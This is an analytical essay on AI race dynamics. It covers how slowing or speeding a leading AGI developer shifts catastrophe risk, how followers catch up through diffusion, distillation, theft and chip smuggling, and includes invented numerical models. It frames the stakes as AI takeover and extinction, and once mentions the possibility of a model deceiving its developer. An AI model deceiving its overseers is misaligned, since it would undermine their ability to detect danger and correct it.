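# Catch-up competitors and whether speeding or slowing AGI helps survival

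## How a shift in timelines changes the odds of survival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build it, and at least two countries, the United States and China, are competing to build it first. Researchers in the field have warned that AI at or beyond this level could cause human extinction or permanently take control from humans. Survival here means that advanced AI does neither.

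The leader is the developer with the most capable AI at a given time, and a follower is a developer behind it that is trying to catch up. A timeline shift is any change that makes AGI arrive earlier or later, for one developer or for all of them. Possible causes include a safety law, a ban on chip exports, a theft of trained models and a new research method. A shift can alter when AGI arrives, who builds it first, and how far ahead the first builder is at that point, but people who argue about slowing AI down often consider only the date.

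On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, announced that the company was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage that gives a language model its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei attributed the delay to a need for stronger safeguards rather than to any incident, and he acknowledged that smaller experiments would continue, which will recover some of the lost time. This is a small example of a unilateral slowdown, in which one developer or country slows while its rivals continue. A common slowdown binds all leading developers at once. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a very large common slowdown, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay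 the creation of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability, a higher bar than AGI) from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

A six-week delay at Anthropic would give safety researchers six more weeks, which by itself should make survival more likely. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) says that people who fear someone will build a machine that seizes the world can either build a harmless machine of equal power first or keep anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. Grace argued that the second response deserved at least a hearing. The first is now the standard objection to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of two competing AI firms, starts from the worry that each firm may expect its rival to keep going if it slows down. If the rival is less careful,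 the world may gain a few weeks but end up with a worse builder. The leader also loses part of its head start, which it may have meant to use for safety work at the end.

A six-week delay can lower or raise the risk, depending on which laboratories it slows. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the hazard that their speed adds, where hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Such a laboratory goes faster than is good for everyone, including itself. This does not mean that any particular laboratory would do good by slowing down, and Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

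### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead can be measured as a raw lead or as a catch-up time, and the two can differ widely. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. The two usually differ because of diffusion, which is the progress a follower gets from the leader's work through publication, copied outputs, staff moves or theft. Once the leader stops, the follower has nothing new to copy, so catching up can take longer than the raw lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses with one leader and one follower, where the follower is six months behind and has a catch-up time of twelve months.

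How long a leader can stop before a follower catches up depends partly on the follower's computing power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing on his own account, uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a leader that has stopped after a little over three halvings, or a little over two years. A follower with a hundredth would need between six and seven halvings, or about four and a half years. These figures assume that research on better algorithms continues at its usual pace. Carlsmith thinks it could well slow down during a pause, because there would be less computing power for experiments, but that AI systems doing the research could also speed it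 up.

Catch-up time is how long a leader can stand still before its competitors draw level. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its lead to slow down and work on safety while still staying ahead. He separates this from "dropping out of the race", where a developer slows or stops even though others will pass it. A developer might drop out because it refuses to be the one who destroys humanity, or because it wants to take some pressure off the others. It can still publish safety research, but it loses any say over how the most capable systems are built, and the developers who stay in continue to pose the danger it wanted to avoid.

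### Stein-Perlman's variables

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2023 that people should specify which slowdown they mean before asking whether slowing AI is good. His account centers on "critical systems", which are AI systems whose deployment would cause an existential catastrophe if they were misaligned (pursued goals their makers did not intend), or which could, if aligned, act decisively enough to remove the danger. He defines these systems by what they could do to the world, so the threshold for a critical system need not be the same as the threshold for AGI.

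He argues that more months before anyone deploys a critical system would allow more alignment research, give governments more chance to act, and provide more opportunity to demonstrate the danger to people who doubt it. Months close to critical systems, which he called crunch time, are worth more because researchers then have something like the dangerous thing to study, and because a laboratory with time to spare can take on the alignment tax, the extra time and resources needed to make a particular system safe. The takeoff period is a related idea, defined as the time from AI that automates AI programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Postponing the start of that period does not necessarily lengthen it. If chips and ideas accumulate during a temporary halt in development, progress afterwards may run faster than before and partly return to its old trend, so that critical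 systems arrive later but the period just before them is shorter.

Late months may not be more valuable than early ones. If safety research doesn't become much more productive as AI systems become more dangerous, there is little reason to save a slowdown for later. It is also hard to know when crunch time has begun. Stein-Perlman expected to see it coming about a year ahead, from the near-dangerous abilities of AI systems, but other people thought in 2023 that it had already started.

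The effect of a measure on safety also depends on whether it slows careful or careless developers. Limits on capability or computing power tend to slow the leading laboratories first, because they reach the limits first. Stein-Perlman counted this as a disadvantage because he thought the leaders at the time were, by luck, fairly safety-conscious. His judgement was about particular companies in a particular year and may not hold for later ones.

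Progress at the leading laboratory helps the others through published research, released models and leaked secrets, so a slowdown by the leader also slows its followers to some degree. The size of the lead matters because it limits how long a careful developer can slow down at the end. Stein-Perlman also counted willingness to coordinate as a factor. He expected it to be greater when there are few leading laboratories, they trust one another, and they are in the same country or allied ones.

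Using these variables, he concluded that whether a slowdown helps depends on who slows down and when. If a careful leader slows down now and alone, he thought the result would be bad, because AGI would come only slightly later and the laboratory would lose its lead, and with it the power to slow things down when that would matter most. If all leading laboratories slow down together during crunch time, he thought the result would be very good. If they do so today, he thought it would be bad again, because developers outside the agreement would use the time to catch up. A joint slowdown that leaves out a serious competitor is in effect a unilateral slowdown by a group. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported nearly the opposite concern from critics, who complained that a slowdown would entrench the largest companies just as others were trying to catch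 up. Whether the leaders keep their lead depends on whether the rules also bind the companies behind them.

Stein-Perlman's *Stopping dangerous AI*, an earlier and more practical piece, simplifies the problem by assuming a single critical deployment. The outcome depends on how much good alignment research has been done by then and how much alignment tax the developer accepts. Both require slowing down near the end, which he attributes to a combination of lead time held by safety-conscious developers and coordination among the leading ones. A developer can therefore gain extra months at the end from its own lead or from an agreement with its rivals, and if a slowdown uses up the lead, an agreement has to provide those months instead.

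### The rule for small changes

Stein-Perlman gave verdicts without numbers. A little algebra shows where such verdicts come from. Let risk be the chance that survival fails, and let it depend on the date when AGI first arrives and on the first builder's lead at that date. Three quantities then describe a small shift:

- *v* is the fall in risk per extra month before AGI.
- *w* is the fall in risk per extra month of lead.
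- *f* is the share of a leader's change in speed that passes to the follower.

Suppose the leader slows so that its AGI arrives one month later. The world gains a month, and risk falls by *v*. The follower slows too, by *f* of a month, because it has less to copy or because it chooses to relax. The lead therefore shrinks by 1 − *f* months, and risk rises by *w*(1 − *f*). Slowing everyone by a month leaves the lead alone. Slowing only the follower leaves the date alone and adds a month of lead. As long as the leader stays first, the changes in risk are:

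| Who slows by one month | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| The leader | −*v* + *w*(1 − *f*) |
| Everyone | −*v* |
| Only the follower | −*w* |

A minus sign means survival becomes more likely. Slowing everyone helps whenever extra time helps, and slowing the follower helps whenever a lead does. Only the leader's row has terms of both signs, so slowing the leader lowers risk only if *v* is greater than *w*(1 − *f*), or equivalently, if *f* is greater than 1 − *v*/*w*. If a month of waiting is worth more than a month of lead, slowing the leader helps even when the follower does not slow at all. If a month of lead is worth three months of waiting, slowing the leader helps only if more than two thirds of the slowdown passes to the follower.

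Speeding the leader up reverses the signs. If *f* is the same in both directions, a small slowdown and a small speed-up cannot both be harmful. Someone who believes that a careful leader does harm by slowing down a little must therefore also believe, under this rule, that it would do good by speeding up a little, though few people who make the first claim openly make the second.

The months in the rule measure how much the arrival of AGI shifts, not how long a pause lasts. A laboratory that postpones a training run by six weeks but later makes up two of them has slowed by four weeks. Both *v* and *w* will change as AGI comes closer, and *v* also depends on how people use the time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard rises with the gap between the most advanced capabilities and what safety research can handle. A pause narrows that gap if safety work continues. If safety work also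 stops, the gap stays the same and the exposure lasts longer, which could make *v* zero or negative.

In larger models, a joint slowdown is also safer than a unilateral one. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 24-month pause that both sides keep leaves a 6.7 percent probability of global catastrophe, compared with 29 percent if the leader pauses alone at the best moment. With a longer takeoff period, the figures are 26.1 and 49 percent. Part of the difference arises because the unilateral pause is shorter. A leader pausing alone can stop for only about twelve months before the follower overtakes it.

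### Two laboratories with invented numbers

An example makes the trade easier to see. All of its numbers are invented, and they are estimates of nothing. Laboratory A is careful and will build AGI in month 24. Laboratory B is careless and will build it in month 30. Let *d* be the number of months after month 24 at which AGI first arrives (negative if it arrives sooner), and let *L* be A's lead in months. If A is first, the risk is

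0.30 × 0.98^*d* + 0.015 × (6 − *L*).

If B is first, the risk is

0.50 × 0.98^*d*.

Each month of waiting removes 2 percent of the remaining risk, whichever laboratory builds AGI. Each month of lead takes another 1.5 percentage points off A's risk, because A spends its lead on safety. B's formula has no such term, on the assumption that a careless laboratory would not spend a lead on safety. For now, *f* is zero, so B keeps its own pace whatever A does.

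| Change | AGI arrives in month | First builder | Its lead (months) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | A | 6 | 0.30 |
| Both slip 6 months | 30 | A | 6 | 0.27 |
| A alone slips 3 months | 27 | A | 3 | 0.33 |
| A alone slips 12 months | 30 | B | 6 | 0.44 |
| B alone slips 6 months | 24 | A | 12 | 0.21 |
| A arrives 6 months sooner | 18 | A | 12 | 0.25 |

If A alone is delayed by three months, the first part of the risk falls from 0.30 to about 0.28, but the three lost months of lead add 0.045, for a total of 0.33. The rule for small changes gives nearly the same answer. Since *v* is about 0.006 at the start and *w* is 0.015, each month of A's delay adds about 0.009. The best entry in the table delays only B, which does not delay AGI. Delaying B by six months lowers the risk by 0.09, compared with about 0.034 for delaying both by six months.

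In the twelve-month slip, the rule stops working after six months. Until then, A remains first and the risk climbs gradually to 0.36. B then takes the lead, and the risk jumps to 0.44. Further delay at A doesn't change the risk, because B will build AGI in month 30 anyway. A has dropped out of the race, in Carlsmith's sense, and B's safety standards apply instead of A's.

All of the damage comes from B's carelessness. If B's formula began with 0.30 instead of 0.50, A's twelve-month slip would lower the risk to 0.27, because AGI would come six months later from a builder as careful as A with a six-month lead. The slip is harmless as long as B's starting figure stays below about 0.34, so a six-month delay in the first AGI makes up for only a small difference in care.

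The risk falls in the last row of the table even though AGI comes six months sooner. The earlier arrival raises the first part of the formula from 0.30 to 0.34, but A's lead grows from six months to twelve, which lowers the risk by 0.09. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, argues likewise that if the United States speeds up, it gains a larger lead over China and can go more slowly later. The note describes this as somewhat paradoxical.

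Leakage can undo the gain from A's speed-up. If a share *f* of the speed-up passes to B, B arrives 6*f* months sooner and the risk is about 0.25 + 0.09*f*. The speed-up becomes harmful once *f* exceeds about 0.57. The small-change rule gives a slightly higher limit, about 0.60, because each further month of hurry adds slightly more risk than the one before. Leakage can also make A's slowdowns beneficial. A three-month slip starts to help when *f* exceeds about 0.61. Even the twelve-month slip helps if three quarters of it passes to B. A then builds AGI in month 36, B would follow in month 39, and the risk is 0.28 instead of the 0.44 it would be without leakage.

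If a lead has no value, A is still careful but no longer uses its head start for safety, perhaps because its investors or its government will not let it wait. The formula for A becomes 0.30 × 0.98^*d*. Delaying A by three months now lowers the risk to 0.28, while speeding it up by six months raises it to 0.34. Both effects are the reverse of what they were before, although neither laboratory's arrival date has changed. Slowing B, previously the best option, now has no effect. A twelve-month slip by A still gives 0.44, because it still puts B first.

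The exact shape of these formulas is not reliable. They imply that a lead of 26 months would bring A's risk to zero, which is implausible. The tenth month of lead presumably reduces A's risk less than the first, which would weaken the case for speeding up a leader who is already far ahead.

### What decides the sign

The effect of a timeline shift depends on *v*, *w*, *f* and the difference in care between the laboratories. People who disagree about slowing AI usually disagree about one of these, often without saying which.

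Carlsmith argues that *v* is positive by comparing the gain from waiting with the dangers that persist until there is safe superintelligence. He uses about 0.1 percent a year for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI, and 0.75 percent a year for the average person's chance of dying. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, more delay would be worthwhile as long as each year of it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He considers that easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. (The invented example assumes a much larger cut, about 6.5 points in the first year.) His calculation assumes an ideal slowdown that covers everyone and ends when it should, and it leaves open whether *v* outweighs what a single developer gives up by slowing alone.

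The timing of the slowdown also matters. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises a hypothetical careful developer to scale up aggressively until AI makes AI software research more than about three times faster, and only then pursue other aims, including a long coordinated pause. In terms of the rule, this assumes that *v* is small in the early months and that a lead gained then will be very valuable later. Both assumptions could be wrong, and the plan fails completely if the developer can't bring itself to stop scaling at that point.

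That possibility is the weak point of *w*. Forethought warns that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead than it would otherwise have had. A lead helps safety only if the project uses it. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, doubts that the industry's competing incentives will allow a slowdown, even though its leaders have asked for one.

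The value of *f* depends largely on how the leader slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from them. It then compares two kinds of restraint. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would slow the American laboratories themselves and cost them part of their lead, though probably not all of it. If the laboratories instead waited longer to release finished models to the public, their own capabilities would grow as before, but Chinese developers would have less to learn from. This is closer to slowing only the follower, and the article suggests it might even widen the true gap.

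*f* also need not be the same for speed-ups and slowdowns. Forethought expects that China might answer an American acceleration with one of its own, which would make *f* high for speed-ups. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint does not slow the race, because every other laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. Anything that passes to a follower in a slowdown therefore has to come from diffusion. Together, these effects mean that a careful leader can raise the risk by moving in either direction. If it speeds up, its rival matches it and everyone loses time, and if it slows down, its rival keeps going and it loses its lead. A leader in that position would do best to hold its pace and look for a slowdown that binds its rivals as well.

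The difference in care between the laboratories determines how bad it is to lose first place, but the rival's plans matter as much as its standards. Carlsmith gives an example of two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Going first therefore lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival is rushing anyway, but raises it by forty if the rival would have waited.

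## How large the leads are and how followers close them

In 2026 the leading American companies were only weeks apart. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

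A company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models, because its own newer model can take the lead from an older one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was on top for more than six months without a break in 2024 and 2025. Some changes at the top mean very little, since Epoch counts any rise in score, however small. In its June 2026 figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the margin of error around each score was more than ten points wide. If we take the scores at face value, Anthropic came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's score 47 days after OpenAI reached it. The postponement Anthropic announced in November 2026 is nearly as long as that 47-day gap.

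### The gap to open-weight and Chinese models

Developers outside this group are months behind. The strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now come from Chinese companies, so people often use the lag of open-weight models to estimate China's. Epoch AI measured that lag for the first five months of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists later results for particular skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Two other sources compare the United States and China directly. One is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls. The other is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which proposes American rules for slowing AI development.

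| Comparison | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight against best closed models, near-ties count as level | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, but the open-weight model must score higher | January–May 2026 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) against closed models | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Open-weight against closed models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
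| Open-weight against closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| China against the United States | May 2026 | "at least several months" | Anthropic |
| China against the United States | August 2026 | 4–8 months | AI Futures Project |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of the rule for calling two models level. For each day of its study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5 percent of the samples. This lenient rule puts the lag at four months, while a plain comparison of scores puts it at six. The open-weight models trailed by eight points on average, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

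The measured size of the lead depends as much on the choice of test. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

Public benchmarks probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares these benchmarks with private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the open-weight lag by almost a factor of two. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the public tests. Private testing also introduces some error in the other direction, because people who test Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions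 secret, and a badly hosted model scores worse than it should.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect measure of China's progress because, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold the weights of their best models. Alibaba released one such model, Qwen3.7-Max, on 19 May 2026. It scored 153.2 on Epoch's index, just below the score Gemini 3 Pro had reached six months earlier. This gap of about six months is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months and close to ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months. The AI Futures Project gives no method for its range, which is best read as the judgment of people who follow the field closely.

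These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The measured lead is wrong when the leader and the follower hold models back for different lengths of time. If the leader keeps a new model in-house for four months and the follower for one, the real lead is three months longer than the released models suggest. Companies that use unreleased models to speed up their own research could widen this hidden part of the lead, though nobody outside can say by how much.

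### Four channels of diffusion

A follower can copy a leader by reading what it publishes. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also release model weights, which others can build on. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight Llama. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

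Releasing a product can help a laboratory's competitors even if the laboratory doesn't publish its method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and disclosed very little about how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 itself helped, because it showed competitors that the approach worked and was worth their effort. A leader can avoid showing them this only by withholding the product. Earlier copying was slower. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with the largest version of Llama 3.

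Rivals can also use distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to imitate its answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, drew more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from the accuser, and they do not show how much the three companies' models improved. Anthropic also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. If so, distillation saves them money and time on work they could do themselves, but more slowly.

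The evidence on staff moves is much thinner. Arbel and Tokson list the poaching of researchers as one way AI knowledge spreads, but they name no case. The effect of staff moves is hard to measure because nobody records what employees remember. They matter most for unpublished know-how. The same article cites stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines as fields where leads have lasted for decades, because competitors need factories and long practice as well as the idea. AI laboratories need large data centers, but their algorithms are much easier to take elsewhere.

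Theft could matter more than the other channels, though few cases are publicly known. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, and they think others may have gone unnoticed. AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against a determined state. Stolen model weights could also close the gap in a day, whereas papers and copied outputs let a follower close it gradually.

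Smuggled chips also help a follower. They let it do more research of its own and, unlike copying, keep helping after the leader stops. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centers. Anthropic treats distillation and this access to chips as the two things that sustain Chinese AI.

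### Gan's catch-up law

The economist Li Gan put this difference into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). Let *G* be the capability gap between leader and follower, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *d* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. (In the earlier example with two laboratories, *d* stood for a delay. Here it is a rate.) The follower's speed is

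*a* + *dG*.

Now suppose the leader halts. Only the follower's progress changes the gap, so the gap shrinks at the speed *a* + *dG*. As it shrinks, there is less to copy, and the follower's speed falls steadily at the rate *d*. At the moment of the halt its speed is *a* + *dG*, which equals *a*(1 + *u*) if *u* stands for *dG*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research. When it draws level there is nothing left to copy, and its speed is just *a*. The speed must therefore fall by a factor of 1 + *u*, and at a steady rate of decline *d* this takes

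ln(1 + *u*)/*d* months.

That is the catch-up time. For the raw lead, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both sides then moved at the speed *a* + *dG*, and the leader was ahead by *G*/(*a* + *dG*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

This ratio is 1 when there is no diffusion, so a halted leader stays ahead for exactly as long as its raw lead. The ratio rises without limit as diffusion increases.

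The AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a raw lead of six months, the ratio is 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, 3.9 times as much as its own research, and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. The next table tracks this follower after the leader halts. One unit of progress is what the leader used to achieve in a month, so the gap starts at 6 units and the follower's speed at 1 unit per month.

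| Months after the halt | Gap | Follower's speed | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months. The rest takes another six months, because by then the follower depends mostly on its own research, which runs at a fifth of the leader's former speed.

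These figures depend heavily on the raw lead. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months, diffusion has to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress when the raw lead is four months and 58 percent when it is eight. When Gan fits a fuller version of the model, in which computing power grows and better models speed up research, diffusion supplies 81 percent of progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share. Gan inferred it from the lag and the catch-up time, which he took from the AI Futures Project, so his model cannot confirm that a halted United States would have a year before a follower caught up. It does show that anyone who expects that year must also expect diffusion to supply a large share of the follower's progress.

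Gan's fuller version assumes that the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed when both have the same capability, which looks too low. Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so 13 percent corresponds to a follower with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Anthropic cites a study in which the United States would have about eleven times China's computing power under tighter export controls. By the same square-root rule, China's own research would then run at about 30 percent of the leader's speed. When Gan tried 27 percent and kept the six-month lag, the catch-up time fell from 12 months to 9.1. China's laboratories may use their chips less well or spread them over more companies, which would lengthen the catch-up time, but a year looks like the high end of the range.

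A leading American company has even less room to pause before another American company overtakes it. American companies have more similar amounts of computing power and do far more of their own research, so a follower among them does not slow down much as it gets close. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader takes 4.4 months to catch up. If the same holds for companies that are a few weeks apart, a leader that stops alone would lose first place to a domestic rival within weeks, long before any Chinese company could overtake it.

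### How slowly a leader can move

A leader that slows down without stopping still adds to its lead while the follower reduces it. Suppose the leader moves at speed *s*, the follower's own research moves at speed *a*, and copying closes a fraction *d* of the gap *G* each month. The gap then changes by *s* − *a* − *dG* each month and settles at (*s* − *a*)/*d*, which is zero or more whenever *s* is at least *a*. A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research is therefore never passed, however much the follower copies, because copying can't take the follower past the model it copies from.

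With the same numbers as before, the follower's own research runs at 0.20 of the leader's normal speed, so the leader can give up almost four fifths of its speed and stay ahead. The two end up as follows at several speeds, with half of the adjustment complete after about five months.

| Leader's speed (normal = 1) | Gap | Raw lead (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
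| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

At a speed of 0.15, below the threshold, the follower passes the leader after about 21 months.

A leader that slows to a quarter of its normal speed is still first, but it could then stop for only six or seven weeks before losing the lead. It has used up nearly all the time it had to respond to bad news, such as a sign that its newest model is deceiving it. A leader at half speed keeps more than half of its original catch-up time.

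In Gan's fuller version, the leader normally puts half of its computing power into capability research, but it would keep the lead indefinitely with a constant 0.86 percent. With 0.5 percent, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because Gan assumes a weak follower. If the follower's own research ran at 30 percent of the leader's speed, the same formula would put the threshold at 4.5 percent, which still leaves the leader a great deal of room to slow down. The formula also takes the follower's efforts as given, so it doesn't account for the follower investing more once it sees an opening.

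### Whether a faster leader pulls its followers along

Arbel and Tokson argue that people who want to race ahead misunderstand the competition. Because AI knowledge leaks, they write, "racing ahead often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind." The AI Futures Project and Stein-Perlman similarly claim that a slower leader slows its followers.

Gan's law supports the first half of the quotation. When the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows, copying becomes more rewarding, and the follower speeds up until its speed has doubled too. The follower still ends up further behind, with the gap in the table above more than doubling from 6.0 to 13.5. But the raw lead, which is measured in time, rises only from 6.0 to 6.8 months. However fast the leader goes, the raw lead cannot exceed 1/*d*, which is about seven and a half months here.

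Suppose AGI is 24 months away for the leader and 30 for the follower. If the leader doubles its speed from today, it builds AGI in month 12, which is 12 months sooner, and the follower builds it in month 18.4, which is 11.6 months sooner. If the leader instead halves its speed, it builds AGI in month 48, which is 24 months later, and the follower builds it in month 52.5, which is 22.5 months later. In the rule for small changes, *f* is the share of the leader's change that passes to the follower. Here it is about 0.95 in both directions. At an *f* of 0.94, slowing a careful leader lowers the risk unless a month of lead is worth more than about sixteen months of waiting.

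A short halt by the leader delays the follower less if it comes late. If the leader stops immediately for three months and then returns to its old speed, the gap has almost two years to grow back, and the follower also arrives nearly three months later. If the leader stops for three months just before AGI, the follower is delayed by only 1.7 months, and *f* drops to 0.56. Late months may still be more valuable for safety work, as Stein-Perlman argued, but under this law a late halt reduces the lead more.

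These figures also give some support to the view that the leader should hurry and then stop. If the leader doubles its speed, reaches AGI in month 12 and stops there, the follower takes another 16.4 months to catch up, compared with 12 months if the leader had kept its normal speed. The leader can therefore pause for 4.4 months longer, but AGI arrives 12 months earlier. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more safety work researchers can do with AGI than without it.

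Under the law, copying speeds up in proportion to the gap, but this could fail when the gap is large. A follower with few chips may be unable to use methods that need many. A leader whose AI systems do most of the research could also speed up without releasing anything, so outsiders would see little to copy. In both cases the leader would pull further ahead than the law predicts. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI systems would give a lasting advantage, because they expect diminishing returns. They also note that a follower would speed up too once its own systems could improve themselves.

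Past leads allow only a loose check of the law. By Epoch AI's scores, the best models improved by about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 1.1 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Over roughly the same period, the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four. The frontier sped up while the lag in months stayed nearly constant, as the law predicts. But Epoch's choice of rule affects the lag by more than this change, so other explanations would fit the figures equally well.

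### Slowing the copying or slowing the research

A government can give its leading companies more time by restricting the follower's own research, for instance by limiting its chips, or by restricting diffusion, for instance through better security. Gan calculates how much a small cut in each would lengthen the catch-up time if made at the moment the leader halts. A 1 percent cut in the follower's own research adds 1 percent of the raw lead, while a 1 percent cut in diffusion adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is six, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the raw lead is four months instead, a 10 percent cut in diffusion adds 0.8 months and the same cut in research adds 0.4. With a raw lead of eight months, those two figures are reversed. Estimates of the raw lead range from four to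 eight months, so it is unclear which restriction is better.

Larger cuts show that diffusion carries the follower through the early part of the catch-up, while its own research has to finish it. The follower in the worked example would need about 30 months to draw level without any diffusion. If it did no research of its own, it would keep getting closer but never draw level. In Gan's fuller version, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the first cut is twice as deep as the second and Gan doesn't estimate what either would take to achieve.

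His comparison also keeps the gap fixed until the leader halts, which understates the effect of cutting diffusion early, because slower copying lets the gap widen while the leader is still advancing. In the simple version of the law, if the leader halts a year after diffusion has halved, the follower would take about 21 months to catch up, compared with about 17 months if the follower's own research had halved instead.

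The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's policy goal of an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If diffusion is as strong as Gan infers, chip controls alone would not be enough, because even if the follower did no research of its own, the raw lead could not exceed 1/*d*, the same seven and a half months as before. A lead of 12 months requires half as much diffusion, and a lead of 24 months a quarter as much. However, Anthropic points out that distillation itself takes computing power, so a shortage of chips would also slow some of the copying.

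Better security takes time to build, which affects when a leader should move fast. AI Futures Project argues that if American companies race to superhuman AI before they can protect it, China could have the same capabilities right after them. A country that slowed its research and sped up its security work might have a larger lead when it reached that level. In Gan's terms, the rate of diffusion would fall over time, so the leader's later discoveries would leak more slowly than its current ones. The argument depends on security improving during the slowdown, since a leader that slowed down and stayed easy to steal from would have a smaller lead and no better protection for it.

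## Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

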